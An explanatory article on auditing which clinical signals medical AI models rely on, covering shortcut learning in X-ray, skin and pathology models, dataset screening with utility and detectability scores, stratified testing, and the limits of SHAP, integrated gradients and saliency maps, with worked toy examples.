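# Auditing the clinical evidence a medical AI relies on, and its stability after transfer, recalibration and retraining

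## What it means for a medical model to rely on clinical evidence

A medical AI model takes in data about a patient, such as an X-ray or laboratory values, and returns a probability, for example that the patient has pneumonia or will die within a month. Developers build most of these models by machine learning, in which a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of past cases with known outcomes. Because the program checks only this fit, the model can rely on anything that was associated with the disease in those cases, including the practices of the hospital that collected them. It can therefore be accurate for reasons no doctor would accept. Auditors try to find out which parts of the input the predictions depend on, and whether this stays the same when the model moves to another hospital or its developers change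 it.

### Beer and knees

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, deliberately gave a model an absurd task. They trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, to predict from knee X-rays alone whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection (over 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*), and were paired with the patients' answers to dietary surveys. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUROC scores of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. On this measure, explained below, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The bean score is weak, but the beer score is not far below what a hip-fracture model, described later, reached on its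 own test images.

The beer predictions probably relied on cues unrelated to beer, such as the clinical centre where an X-ray was taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had already trained a network of the same type to identify the centre an X-ray came from, with over 95% accuracy, and had found that patients and their outcomes differed between centres. A network could therefore identify the centre from the image and use it to infer something about who the patients are and how they live. Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* adds race, sex and the model of X-ray machine to the list, and treats it as settled that the beer predictions came from these cues. The researchers were more careful, writing that a network's ability to learn to detect a variable "merely establishes potential",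 since a network trained for another task may or may not use that variable.

When the researchers removed differences in manufacturer or site, the models still found other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts to fix the problem as only marginally successful. Hill said that a model kept from learning one element will learn another that it previously ignored. This is what one should expect if the cues overlap. Site, machine, year and patient mix are correlated, so each carries part of the same information about drinking. If the manufacturer is hidden, the network may still recover the site from the way technicians there place a label, because training favors any remaining cue that lowers the error.

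### Signals, reliance and a model with two inputs

A signal is anything in the input that carries information about the outcome, such as a lung opacity (a whitish patch where an X-ray should show air), a lactate value, or a scanner's text marker in the corner of the image. A model relies on a signal if changing that signal, with the rest of the input held fixed, changes the output. A model's evidence basis is the set of signals that affect its output, with the size and direction of each effect. A model encodes a signal if someone can read it from the model's internal values, whether or not it affects the output. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) and *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) both found that encoding a signal does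 not prove that a model relies on it.

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but is not the clinical evidence the model is meant to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same source as the training data but badly on data that differ systematically. The definition used here does not require failure, because an auditor would rather find a shortcut before it fails.

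A toy model makes these terms concrete. It predicts pneumonia from two yes-or-no signals:

log-odds of pneumonia = −3 + 2 × (lung opacity present) + 1.5 × (portable-scanner marker present)

"Present" counts as 1 and "absent" as 0. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) turns them back into a risk. Hospital staff wheel portable scanners to patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so the marker does say something about the patient. There are four possible risks:

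| Lung opacity | Portable marker | Log-odds | Risk of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −3 | 4.7% |
| no | yes | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| yes | no | −1 | 26.9% |
| yes | yes | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The evidence this model relies on can be read directly from its parameters. An opacity multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the marker multiplies them by about 4.5. If a patient with clear lungs is X-rayed in bed instead of downstairs, which adds the marker, the predicted risk rises from 4.7% to 18.2% even though the chest is the same. A real image network has millions of parameters, none of them labelled "marker", so it takes experiments to establish that the network relies on the marker.

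### A shortcut can be true

Many shortcuts are real regularities rather than flukes in the data. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip radiographs, along with facts about the patients (age, sex, a recent fall) and about hospital process (which scanner, which department, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority). Of the 19 patient and process variables, 15 had a statistically significant association with fracture. The process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a network given only the image.

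The team then tested how much of that 0.78 came from detecting fractures. They built test sets in which patients without a fracture resembled those with one. Matching on age and sex barely lowered the score, to 0.76. Matching on all patient variables lowered it to 0.67, and adding the process variables lowered it to 0.52, which is close to chance. Another group's hip-fracture model stayed at 0.99 under the same procedure, although with fewer variables to match on, so a model that detects fractures can evidently still score well on matched test sets.

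Risk models built on patient records have the same problem as imaging models. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients treated in one year at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. StatsChat's *Briefly* (2018) points out that, for one test, an order at 5 a.m. was a worse sign than an unfavourable result from an order at 5 p.m. Clinicians usually order tests at odd hours because they are worried about the patient, so a model that uses order times is relying on the clinicians' judgement.

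These associations hold because of how one hospital sorts its patients. At another hospital, with different scanners and a different hour for routine blood draws, the same signal may be uninformative or point to the opposite conclusion. This is one way models fail at new hospitals. Age is a harder case because older people break their hips more often almost everywhere, yet a dataset can still exaggerate the link, for instance if one clinic supplied most of the elderly fracture patients and another most of the healthy young people. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* makes this point about sex and peripheral artery disease: the causal link may be real, but the dataset may overstate it, so that a model relies on sex too heavily.

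### Who decides what counts as clinical evidence

Training data can't settle which solution is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left. The network could have solved the task using shape, position or the number of white pixels, and it learned position. They describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder", because nothing in the training images favours shape, the feature people expect the network to learn.

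*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 65 papers to see how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. Very few of the papers used the statistical definition, that the relation is non-causal. The review found four working criteria instead: a model should use correlations that are relevant to the task, that generalise to unseen data, that a human would use, or that do no social or ethical harm. These criteria give different results for the portable-scanner marker. The marker is irrelevant to what is in the lungs, and it generalises only as far as hospitals use portable scanners in the same way. But a radiologist knows that a bedside film means a sick patient, so a human would arguably use it. Whether it does harm depends on which patients the model then misses.

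So people have to decide before the audit what counts as fair evidence for a stated use, and the developers and the clinicians who will act on the output are the obvious ones to do it. If the tool is supposed to predict which inpatients will deteriorate, the bedside scan may be fair evidence. If it is supposed to tell a doctor what the image shows, the marker is a shortcut even while it is true, because the doctor already knows where the patient is lying and will count that fact twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this double counting by combining the image model's output with the patient and process data afterwards, as an unsuspecting clinician might. The combination scored 0.90, a small but real loss compared with 0.91 for a model that took in everything together. Brown and colleagues count the effect of an attribute such as age as a shortcut when it makes the model less fair without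 considerably improving its performance, and they let the user decide what "considerably" means.

Knowing why a signal goes with a disease helps people decide whether a model should rely on it. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses sunlight as an example. Sunlight is a causal signal for skin cancer because it damages skin cells, so less sunlight means less cancer. Sunlight also raises vitamin D, so a person's vitamin D level predicts skin damage, but taking supplements does not repair DNA. The vitamin D level is merely predictive because it shares a cause with the damage. A diagnostic signal, such as the visible change a melanoma makes in the skin, is an effect of the disease.

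A doctor who treats a merely predictive signal as causal will try to change it and achieve nothing. An auditor who treats it as diagnostic will expect it to stay linked to the disease from place to place, but the link depends on local arrangements. Some merely predictive signals are stable, though. In Bell and Wang's example, the brightness of the night tracks the tides because both depend on the moon. Diagnostic signals can also mislead. Brain atrophy is an effect of both Alzheimer's disease and age, and according to *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine*, a classifier that looks at atrophy alone may do worse on younger patients with the disease and on healthy older people.

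### Three measures that do not show the evidence basis

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with pneumonia have predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3, and three without it have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Matching each patient who has pneumonia with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly, all but the pair with 0.3 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so dividing them all by 100 would not change it, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

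Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a risk of 20% to each of 100 patients and 20 of them are ill, it is well calibrated for that group. If 40 are ill, its estimate was half the true risk. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues examined ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the sum of its predicted risks.

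A decision threshold is the risk at which clinicians act. For ADNEX a common choice is 10%, above which surgeons plan a more extensive operation. At that threshold the model put 578 women in the high-risk group, 414 with cancer and 164 without. Of the 316 women below it, 20 had cancer. Choosing 10% is a value judgement that up to nine unnecessary extensive operations are acceptable for each necessary one. The threshold also determines how much a shortcut matters. In the toy model, a patient with clear lungs and a portable marker has a predicted risk of 18.2%, so the marker alone is enough to trigger action at a 10% threshold. At a 50% threshold, an opacity leads to action only if the marker is also present.

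### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. The group distinguishes three kinds of shift. X denotes the inputs and y the outcome.

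Covariate drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X). In one case, a software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests three times as often.

Target drift is a change in the outcome rate, P(y). *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports an extreme case. At Duke, where the model came from, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset.

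In concept drift, the relation between the inputs X and the label y, P(y|X), changes. For example, when a guideline lowers the diagnostic cut-off for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, the label for the same HbA1c value can immediately change from healthy to diabetic.

One kind of shift rarely occurs alone. Emory's patients, for example, were also younger than Duke's. Castro and colleagues use finer categories, which separate a change of patients from a change of scanner, and describe how two shifts together can lead a model to learn a shortcut. In their example, a prostate cancer model trained mostly on younger men imaged in a high-resolution research scanner may learn that image quality predicts cancer. Rotalinti and colleagues warn that any of the three kinds of shift can reduce accuracy, so a fall in accuracy does not identify its cause.

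For a model with a shortcut, the change in the relation is the dangerous one. Suppose a second hospital uses portable scanners for everybody, so that the marker gives no information about how ill a patient is, and suppose the true risks there are 4.7% with clear lungs and 26.9% with an opacity. The toy model will predict 18.2% and 62.2%. These overestimates won't affect its AUROC, because the marker adds the same 1.5 to every patient's log-odds and so doesn't change how the patients are ranked.

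### What transfer, recalibration and retraining leave fixed

Transfer means using a model, with its parameters unchanged, at a site whose data did not train it. The numbers in the formula (−3, 2 and 1.5) stay the same, and so does the model's response to any given image. Only the patients and the meaning of the signals can differ.

Recalibration adjusts a model's output probabilities to local outcome rates without changing how the model processes the input. The usual method computes new log-odds as a + b × (old log-odds), with a and b fitted to local patients; a simpler version fits only a. As long as b is positive, the ranking of patients by predicted probability stays the same. The relative weights of the signals also stay the same. For example, *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* updated a fertility-treatment model in several ways. Recalibration shrank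 every coefficient to about three quarters of its old size, and the coefficient for sperm injection (as against ordinary IVF) went from 0.216 to 0.161. Re-estimating the coefficients individually reduced it to −0.006 and changed the sign of the coefficient for male infertility.

At the all-portable hospital, recalibration would subtract 1.5 from every patient's log-odds and correct every risk, but the model would still rely on the marker. If the hospital later installed a fixed scanner, a patient with an opacity and no marker would get a risk of 7.6% instead of 26.9% and drop below a 10% threshold. *Learning from drops* follows a common rule of thumb in suggesting that recalibration may be enough when a model still ranks patients well but its risks are systematically off, and that more extensive revision is for cases where the associations between predictors and outcome have changed. That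 rule is hard to apply here, because the association has changed but the ranking doesn't show it.

Retraining refits some or all of the parameters on new data, and fine-tuning is retraining that starts from the existing ones. Neither is guaranteed to preserve any part of the evidence basis or to remove the shortcut. The marker never varies in the all-portable hospital's data, so those data do not determine its coefficient. Ordinary gradient descent, starting from the old parameters, would split the correction evenly between the constant and the marker, leaving the marker with a weight of 0.75.

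## Screening the data for signals a model could exploit

An auditor can test whether a model relies on a portable-scanner marker only if someone already suspects the marker. Medical data contain too many signals to test each one on every model, so it makes sense to start by screening the training cases for signals that would have helped a model predict the label and that it could have detected in the input. This screening doesn't require the finished model, and the results apply to every model trained on the same data for the same task.

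### Drawing up the list

Most candidate signals come from the metadata, the facts stored with each case, such as the patient's age, the clinic and the size of the image. Clinicians can add others from what they know about how the data were collected, such as which moles get a ruler laid beside them. Published failures are another source. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) cites models that used rulers as a cue for melanoma, and others that used a chest drain as a cue for a collapsed lung, the condition the drain treats. *CAMEO* (2026) lists rulers and the tone of the healthy skin around a lesion as recurring shortcuts in collections of dermoscopy images, the magnified photographs dermatologists take of moles. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians had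 drawn on the skin.

Pavlak and colleagues, a team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, worried that auditors without a systematic method would check only legally protected categories, such as sex and race, and miss other signals, such as rulers that appear in images. They built a screening procedure for images, which *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. In G-AUDIT, an attribute is any recorded property of the patient or of how staff collected the data. Each attribute gets two scores, utility and detectability.

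### Utility

Utility is the amount of information an attribute A gives about the label Y. G-AUDIT measures it as mutual information:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y), the entropy of the label, measures how uncertain the label is. It is 1 bit when malignant and benign are equally likely and 0 when the label is certain. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.

The Jerusalem Post describes a dataset that shows how this works. Its images came from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic, which had cameras of different quality. The cancer clinic's images often included rulers, because its staff were tracking the growth of tumours. Suppose the numbers were as follows (they are invented), and that within each clinic rulers were equally common beside malignant and benign lesions:

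| Clinic | Images | Malignant | With a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer clinic | 1,000 | 600 | 700 |
| General clinic | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Overall, 35% of the lesions are malignant, so the uncertainty about malignancy, H(Y), is 0.93 bits. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.72 bits, a utility of 0.21. Camera quality has the same utility, since each clinic has its own camera. Knowing only whether there is a ruler reduces the uncertainty to 0.86 bits, a utility of 0.07. All of the ruler's utility comes from the clinic. Most rulers are in the cancer clinic, so 54% of lesions with a ruler are malignant, against 23% of those without.

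A model that learned this would fail outside the two clinics. Mathias Unberath, one of G-AUDIT's developers, asks what happens when somebody uses such a model with a smartphone: "There's no ruler. The camera quality is completely irrelevant." The model would give a melanoma a lower score if it was photographed at home without a ruler.

Drenkow and colleagues report utilities on a rescaled measure rather than in bits, so that a chance association scores about 0 and an attribute identical to the label scores 1.

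### Detectability

A skin model receives the photograph but not the clinic's name, so it can exploit the clinic as a signal only if the clinic can be predicted from the photograph. To test this, the auditor trains a separate network, called a surrogate, to predict the attribute (here, the clinic) from the input. The auditor splits the data into several parts, trains a surrogate on all but one, predicts the attribute for the part left out, and repeats this until every case has a prediction from a surrogate that was not trained on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true attributes.

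A surrogate's success can be misleading, because it could guess "cancer clinic" simply by recognising melanoma. Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this by giving each image a random tag, more often "present" when the lesion was malignant, without changing the image itself. Networks trained to predict the tag performed well above chance, although the images contained no visible sign of it. When the team measured the information the images carried about the tag separately among malignant and benign cases, it fell to zero.

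G-AUDIT deals with this by training one surrogate on the malignant cases and another on the benign ones, then pooling their predictions. Pooling can reintroduce a little information about the label. If the first surrogate always predicts "ruler" and the second always predicts "no ruler", the pooled predictions may beat chance without using the images. This leak can't be much larger than the attribute's utility, though, and the utilities in the skin results below are tiny.

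In intensive-care data, by contrast, the outcome depends on the patient's condition, so separating cases by outcome would create associations that don't exist among patients in general. For example, even if wounds and serious disease are unrelated overall, patients who died without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, because their deaths must have had another cause. For such tasks, G-AUDIT trains a single surrogate on all the cases.

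### What the ranking found

G-AUDIT plots each attribute's utility against its detectability, with no formula for merging the two scores. Attributes that score high on both are the first to investigate. Clinicians then have to remove legitimate evidence from this group, because a real symptom would also score high on both.

Pavlak and colleagues tested whether such a ranking predicts loss of accuracy by adding artefacts, such as image compression, to skin photographs. They trained classifiers on the altered images, then tested them with the association reversed, so that every benign lesion had the artefact and no malignant one did. Accuracy fell more when the artefact had higher utility. Among artefacts of equal utility, it fell more for those that were more detectable (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80). The screen missed four of the 36 combinations of artefact and utility, all involving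 compression so light that it barely affected the classifiers.

Drenkow and colleagues then ran G-AUDIT on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with the task reduced to malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
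| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of a photograph in pixels has nothing to do with cancer, but it can stand in for the camera or the clinic. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions before training the surrogates, and the surrogates could still recover the original size. Anyone who assumes that standardising images removes this kind of signal should find that worrying. Skin colour is the opposite case. It was fairly easy to read from the image but gave no information about malignancy in this collection, so it offered no shortcut. (A model may still do worse on dark skin if it saw little of it, which is a different fault and one that utility does not measure.)

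To measure how much a utility as small as 0.05 could affect accuracy, the team planted a fully visible artificial mark with a chosen utility, trained classifiers, and tested them on images where the mark's association with the label was reversed. AUROC fell by about 0.2 when the mark's utility matched that of year, height or width. This drop is close to a worst case, because few real attributes are as easy to read as a planted mark and few hospitals will reverse an association completely.

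The attributes recorded for ISIC 2019 do not include rulers. Pavlak and colleagues had that attribute for HAM10000, an older collection of 10,015 skin images from two sites. They ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and ink markings. The source ranks above the ruler in both HAM10000 and the invented two-clinic data, probably because a ruler is only one of the things that differ between sites. Skin type ranked second in HAM10000 but had no utility in ISIC 2019, so a ranking from one dataset should not be carried over to another.

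For text, Drenkow and colleagues used 5,201 excerpts from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The task was to decide whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient, as "claims" does in "the patient claims to brush their teeth". In two of the three versions of the task, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. This doesn't rule out race and sex as signals a model could exploit, because specialty is partly a proxy for both. The obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

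The tabular test used 34,386 intensive-care records, with death as the label. Many attributes are columns in the input, so high detectability is expected. The easily recovered ones included ventilator use, drugs that raise blood pressure, and the absence of a temperature reading. An empty temperature field reflects what staff did, much like the order times that Agniel and colleagues studied in Boston. The blood-pressure drugs are harder to judge because they show both that a patient is in shock and that a doctor has already noticed.

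### Holding the suspect signal constant

Once a model exists, labels and metadata allow two simple checks. The first is to measure performance within strata, groups of cases that share the same value of the suspect signal. For the two invented clinics, a model that uses only camera quality has an AUROC of 0.77 on the pooled images, because most malignant lesions come from the cancer clinic's camera. Within either clinic the camera never varies, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The matched test sets that Badgeley and colleagues built for hip fractures worked on the same principle.

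The strata also have to be comparable in other ways. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* gives age groups as an example. Diagnoses may differ between them, but the mix of slide scanners should not, or a difference between scanners will look like a difference between ages. Each stratum also has to be large enough. ICT&health's *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld* reports a review by researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Only 83 gave performance by sex, age or ethnicity. In the tuberculosis studies, which the reviewers examined more closely, 67% of the datasets risked having too few patients for a reliable analysis by sex. Sex, age and ethnicity are easy to record, so testing by scanner or ward is probably no more common.

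The second check compares the model with a baseline that receives only the suspect signal, or only a simple grade that clinicians already assign. In the invented clinics, a camera-only baseline scores 0.77, so an image network's score of 0.80 on the pooled data is little evidence that it uses more than the camera signal. In the hip-fracture study, the hospital-process variables alone scored higher than the image network.

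### Tumour slides and the BRAF gene

In a 2026 study in Nature Biomedical Engineering, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues applied both checks to cancer pathology models that predict biomarkers, molecular features of a tumour that guide treatment, from scans of ordinary stained tissue slides. Reliable predictions could spare patients a slower and more expensive molecular test. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer and compared several leading types of model.

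The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) describes strong correlations between biomarkers across the datasets, with some mutations tending to occur in the same tumours and others tending to exclude each other. Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA that the cell has failed to repair. A model trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore score well by recognising tumours with MSI. It will then tend to overestimate the chance of a BRAF mutation in patients who have only MSI, and to miss the mutation in patients without MSI. The researchers' ideal was a model that predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue.

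*AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, from the University of Warwick, reports that accuracy fell substantially when researchers tested the models within strata, such as only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers. The Pathologist adds that models predicting MSI in colorectal cancer did worse once the researchers stratified by linked molecular features, and that stratifying by grade or total number of mutations produced similar declines.

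The baseline was tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. For certain biomarkers, the AI systems had accuracy scores of just over 80%, compared with about 75% for grade alone. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author, said that if a model can't add information to the grade, "we've just automated a shortcut". The researchers still see a use for the models in triage and research, but not as replacements for molecular tests.

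The drop within strata is strong evidence that part of the headline accuracy came from differences between the groups, but weaker evidence about how any one model works. High-grade tumours may be harder to tell apart, in which case even the ideal model would score lower on them. If a mutation itself makes a tumour more aggressive, holding the grade constant also removes some of that mutation's real effect along with the shortcut. The comparison with grade is also inconclusive, because two predictors can reach similar scores using different evidence. A more direct test is to measure how much a simple model based on grade improves when the AI's output is added.

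### What a screen misses

An attribute can be ranked only if somebody recorded it. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) developed a way to test for two attributes without such records: image contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its software. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, altered the contrast or sharpness of half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Because no image showed disease, the networks could learn only the alteration. If contrast is unrelated to the label in another dataset, a network trained on contrast should score near 0.5 there. The networks detected a strong contrast difference between real X-rays and synthetic ones from an image generator, and both a contrast and a sharpness shortcut in one public COVID-19 collection. However, someone must think of an attribute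 before training a network to detect it, and the team notes that other such shortcuts may exist.

Screening attributes one at a time also misses combinations. If rulers appeared with malignant lesions at one clinic and with benign ones at another, the ruler could have no utility overall and still be a good cue for a network that can recognise the clinic. Detectability also varied between types of surrogate in the intensive-care data, and not always in line with the surrogates' strength, so Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several.

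Even a correct ranking of signals shows only what a model could have used. Two networks trained on the same skin photographs will get the same screening result, even if one relies on the ruler in the image and the other mostly on the lesion. To tell them apart, an auditor has to alter the ruler and check whether each network's prediction changes.

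## Attribution scores and saliency maps

Attribution methods are meant to find signals that are missing from the auditor's list as well as those on it. They assign part of a single prediction to each input feature or image region, so a ruler in an image should get a high score if the model relies on it, even if nobody thought to check for rulers. The scores for an image form a saliency map.

Researchers now compute attributions almost routinely. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP, a popular attribution method, to models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hourly records of 40,336 intensive-care patients. The 40 input variables include the hospital admission time and a unit identifier, which are process signals an auditor would want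 scored.

### Shapley values by hand

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features. The winnings are the gap between the model's output for one patient and its average output over background data, a set of patients the auditor picks for comparison. Feature i receives

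φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have this patient's values and the other features have values from the background. The second bracket is the amount feature i adds to that average once S is known. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

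The toy pneumonia model gives log-odds of 0.5 for a patient with both a lung opacity and a portable-scanner marker. Suppose that 20% of the background patients have an opacity, 40% have a marker, and the two are unrelated.

| Known about the patient | Average log-odds |
|---|---|
| nothing | −3 + 0.4 + 0.6 = −2.0 |
| opacity | −3 + 2 + 0.6 = −0.4 |
| marker | −3 + 0.4 + 1.5 = −1.1 |
| both | −3 + 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 |

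With two features there are two orderings, so each weight is ½:

φ(opacity) = ½ × (−0.4 + 2.0) + ½ × (0.5 + 1.1) = 1.6

φ(marker) = ½ × (−1.1 + 2.0) + ½ × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.9

They add up to 2.5, the difference between the average of −2.0 and this patient's 0.5. For a linear model with unrelated features, a quicker method is to multiply the weight by the difference between the patient's value and the background mean: 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6.

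Averaging over orderings matters when the output isn't linear. On the risk scale, the opacity adds 25 percentage points if it is considered first but 35 if the marker is already known. The Shapley values are 30 points for the opacity and 16 for the marker, on top of an average risk of 16%.

### The answer depends on the comparison

Suppose the toy model moves to the hospital that uses portable scanners for everybody, and that hospital's patients become the background. They all have the marker, so its attribution becomes 1.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The model still relies on the marker, but a careless auditor would conclude that the shortcut had gone. Measuring attribution drift between hospitals requires a fixed background, because changing the background can produce drift by itself.

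Another problem is that SHAP can credit a feature the model does not use if it is correlated with one the model does use. Suppose the data also include a ward column that matches the marker perfectly, and the model gives it a weight of zero. To score the ward, SHAP needs the model's average output when the ward is known but the marker is not. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over patients from the same ward, who all have the same marker value. The two columns therefore split the credit, 0.45 each.

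Their practical approximations instead assume that features are independent, and draw the marker from the whole background. This gives 0.9 to the marker and nothing to the ward, which correctly describes what the model relies on. But it means running the model on patients who can't exist, with a portable marker and a ward that has no portable scanner, and a complicated model may behave oddly on them.

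A different model could put a weight of 0.75 on each of the two columns. It would give every real patient the same prediction as the original, so no accuracy test on real patients could distinguish the two models. SHAP as defined couldn't distinguish them either, but the version that assumes independence could. Since the data don't favour either model, refitting may well move credit from one column to the other without changing the predictions.

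To summarise a whole model, people usually average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over many patients. In the toy model with the original background, this average is 0.64 for the opacity and 0.72 for the marker. The marker ranks higher despite its smaller weight because it varies more from patient to patient. A rare feature can have a small average even when its effect is large. If 1% of patients had a chest drain and the drain added 3 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds by 20, its average would be only 0.06.

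A high rank means that the feature moved this model's outputs a lot among these patients. It doesn't mean that the feature causes the disease, or that the model would be less accurate without it. Because the ranking uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. Scores can also mislead when data are missing. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues replaced missing values with the median, so lactate could receive a score in a patient whose lactate nobody had measured.

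### Scoring pixels

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 features, too many to try every subset, so many image methods use gradients instead. The gradient for a pixel measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Gradients can mislead when the output has levelled off. If three signs of pneumonia have already pushed the model's output to its ceiling, a small change to any one of them has no effect, and all three get attribution scores near zero.

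Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by measuring on the way up. The auditor picks a baseline image, typically all black, and blends it into the real image in small steps. At each step the software computes the gradient for every pixel. It then averages each pixel's gradients over the steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value:

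IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the image, b is the baseline, f is the model's output, and α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all image). The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for the baseline. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%, and the choice of baseline remains an open question.

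The baseline serves the same purpose as the background data in SHAP. For the toy patient, with "neither signal present" as the baseline, integrated gradients gives scores of 2 and 1.5, while SHAP gave 1.6 and 0.9. A black baseline causes a problem on chest X-rays, because a pixel that is already black scores zero however the model uses it. Air is black on an X-ray, so the dark rim of air beside a collapsed lung can get only a score near zero.

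Grad-CAM, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on larger areas:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the output of the last convolutional layer. This is a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each with high values where the network has detected some learned pattern.
2. Compute the gradient of the score for the chosen diagnosis with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map, which gives that map a single weight.
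4. Multiply the feature maps by their weights, add them up, and set negative totals to zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

In a standard ResNet the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. Step 4 also erases any evidence against the diagnosis.

### Maps from a ruined network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the maps. This destroys what the network learned, so the maps should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop, a variant of backpropagation that discards negative gradients, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained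 model.

Integrated gradients fell in between. Randomising layers scrambled the signs of its scores almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. This is probably because the method multiplies by the pixel values, which puts the picture back into the map. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation. The maps also showed the shape of the input when the team trained networks on shuffled labels.

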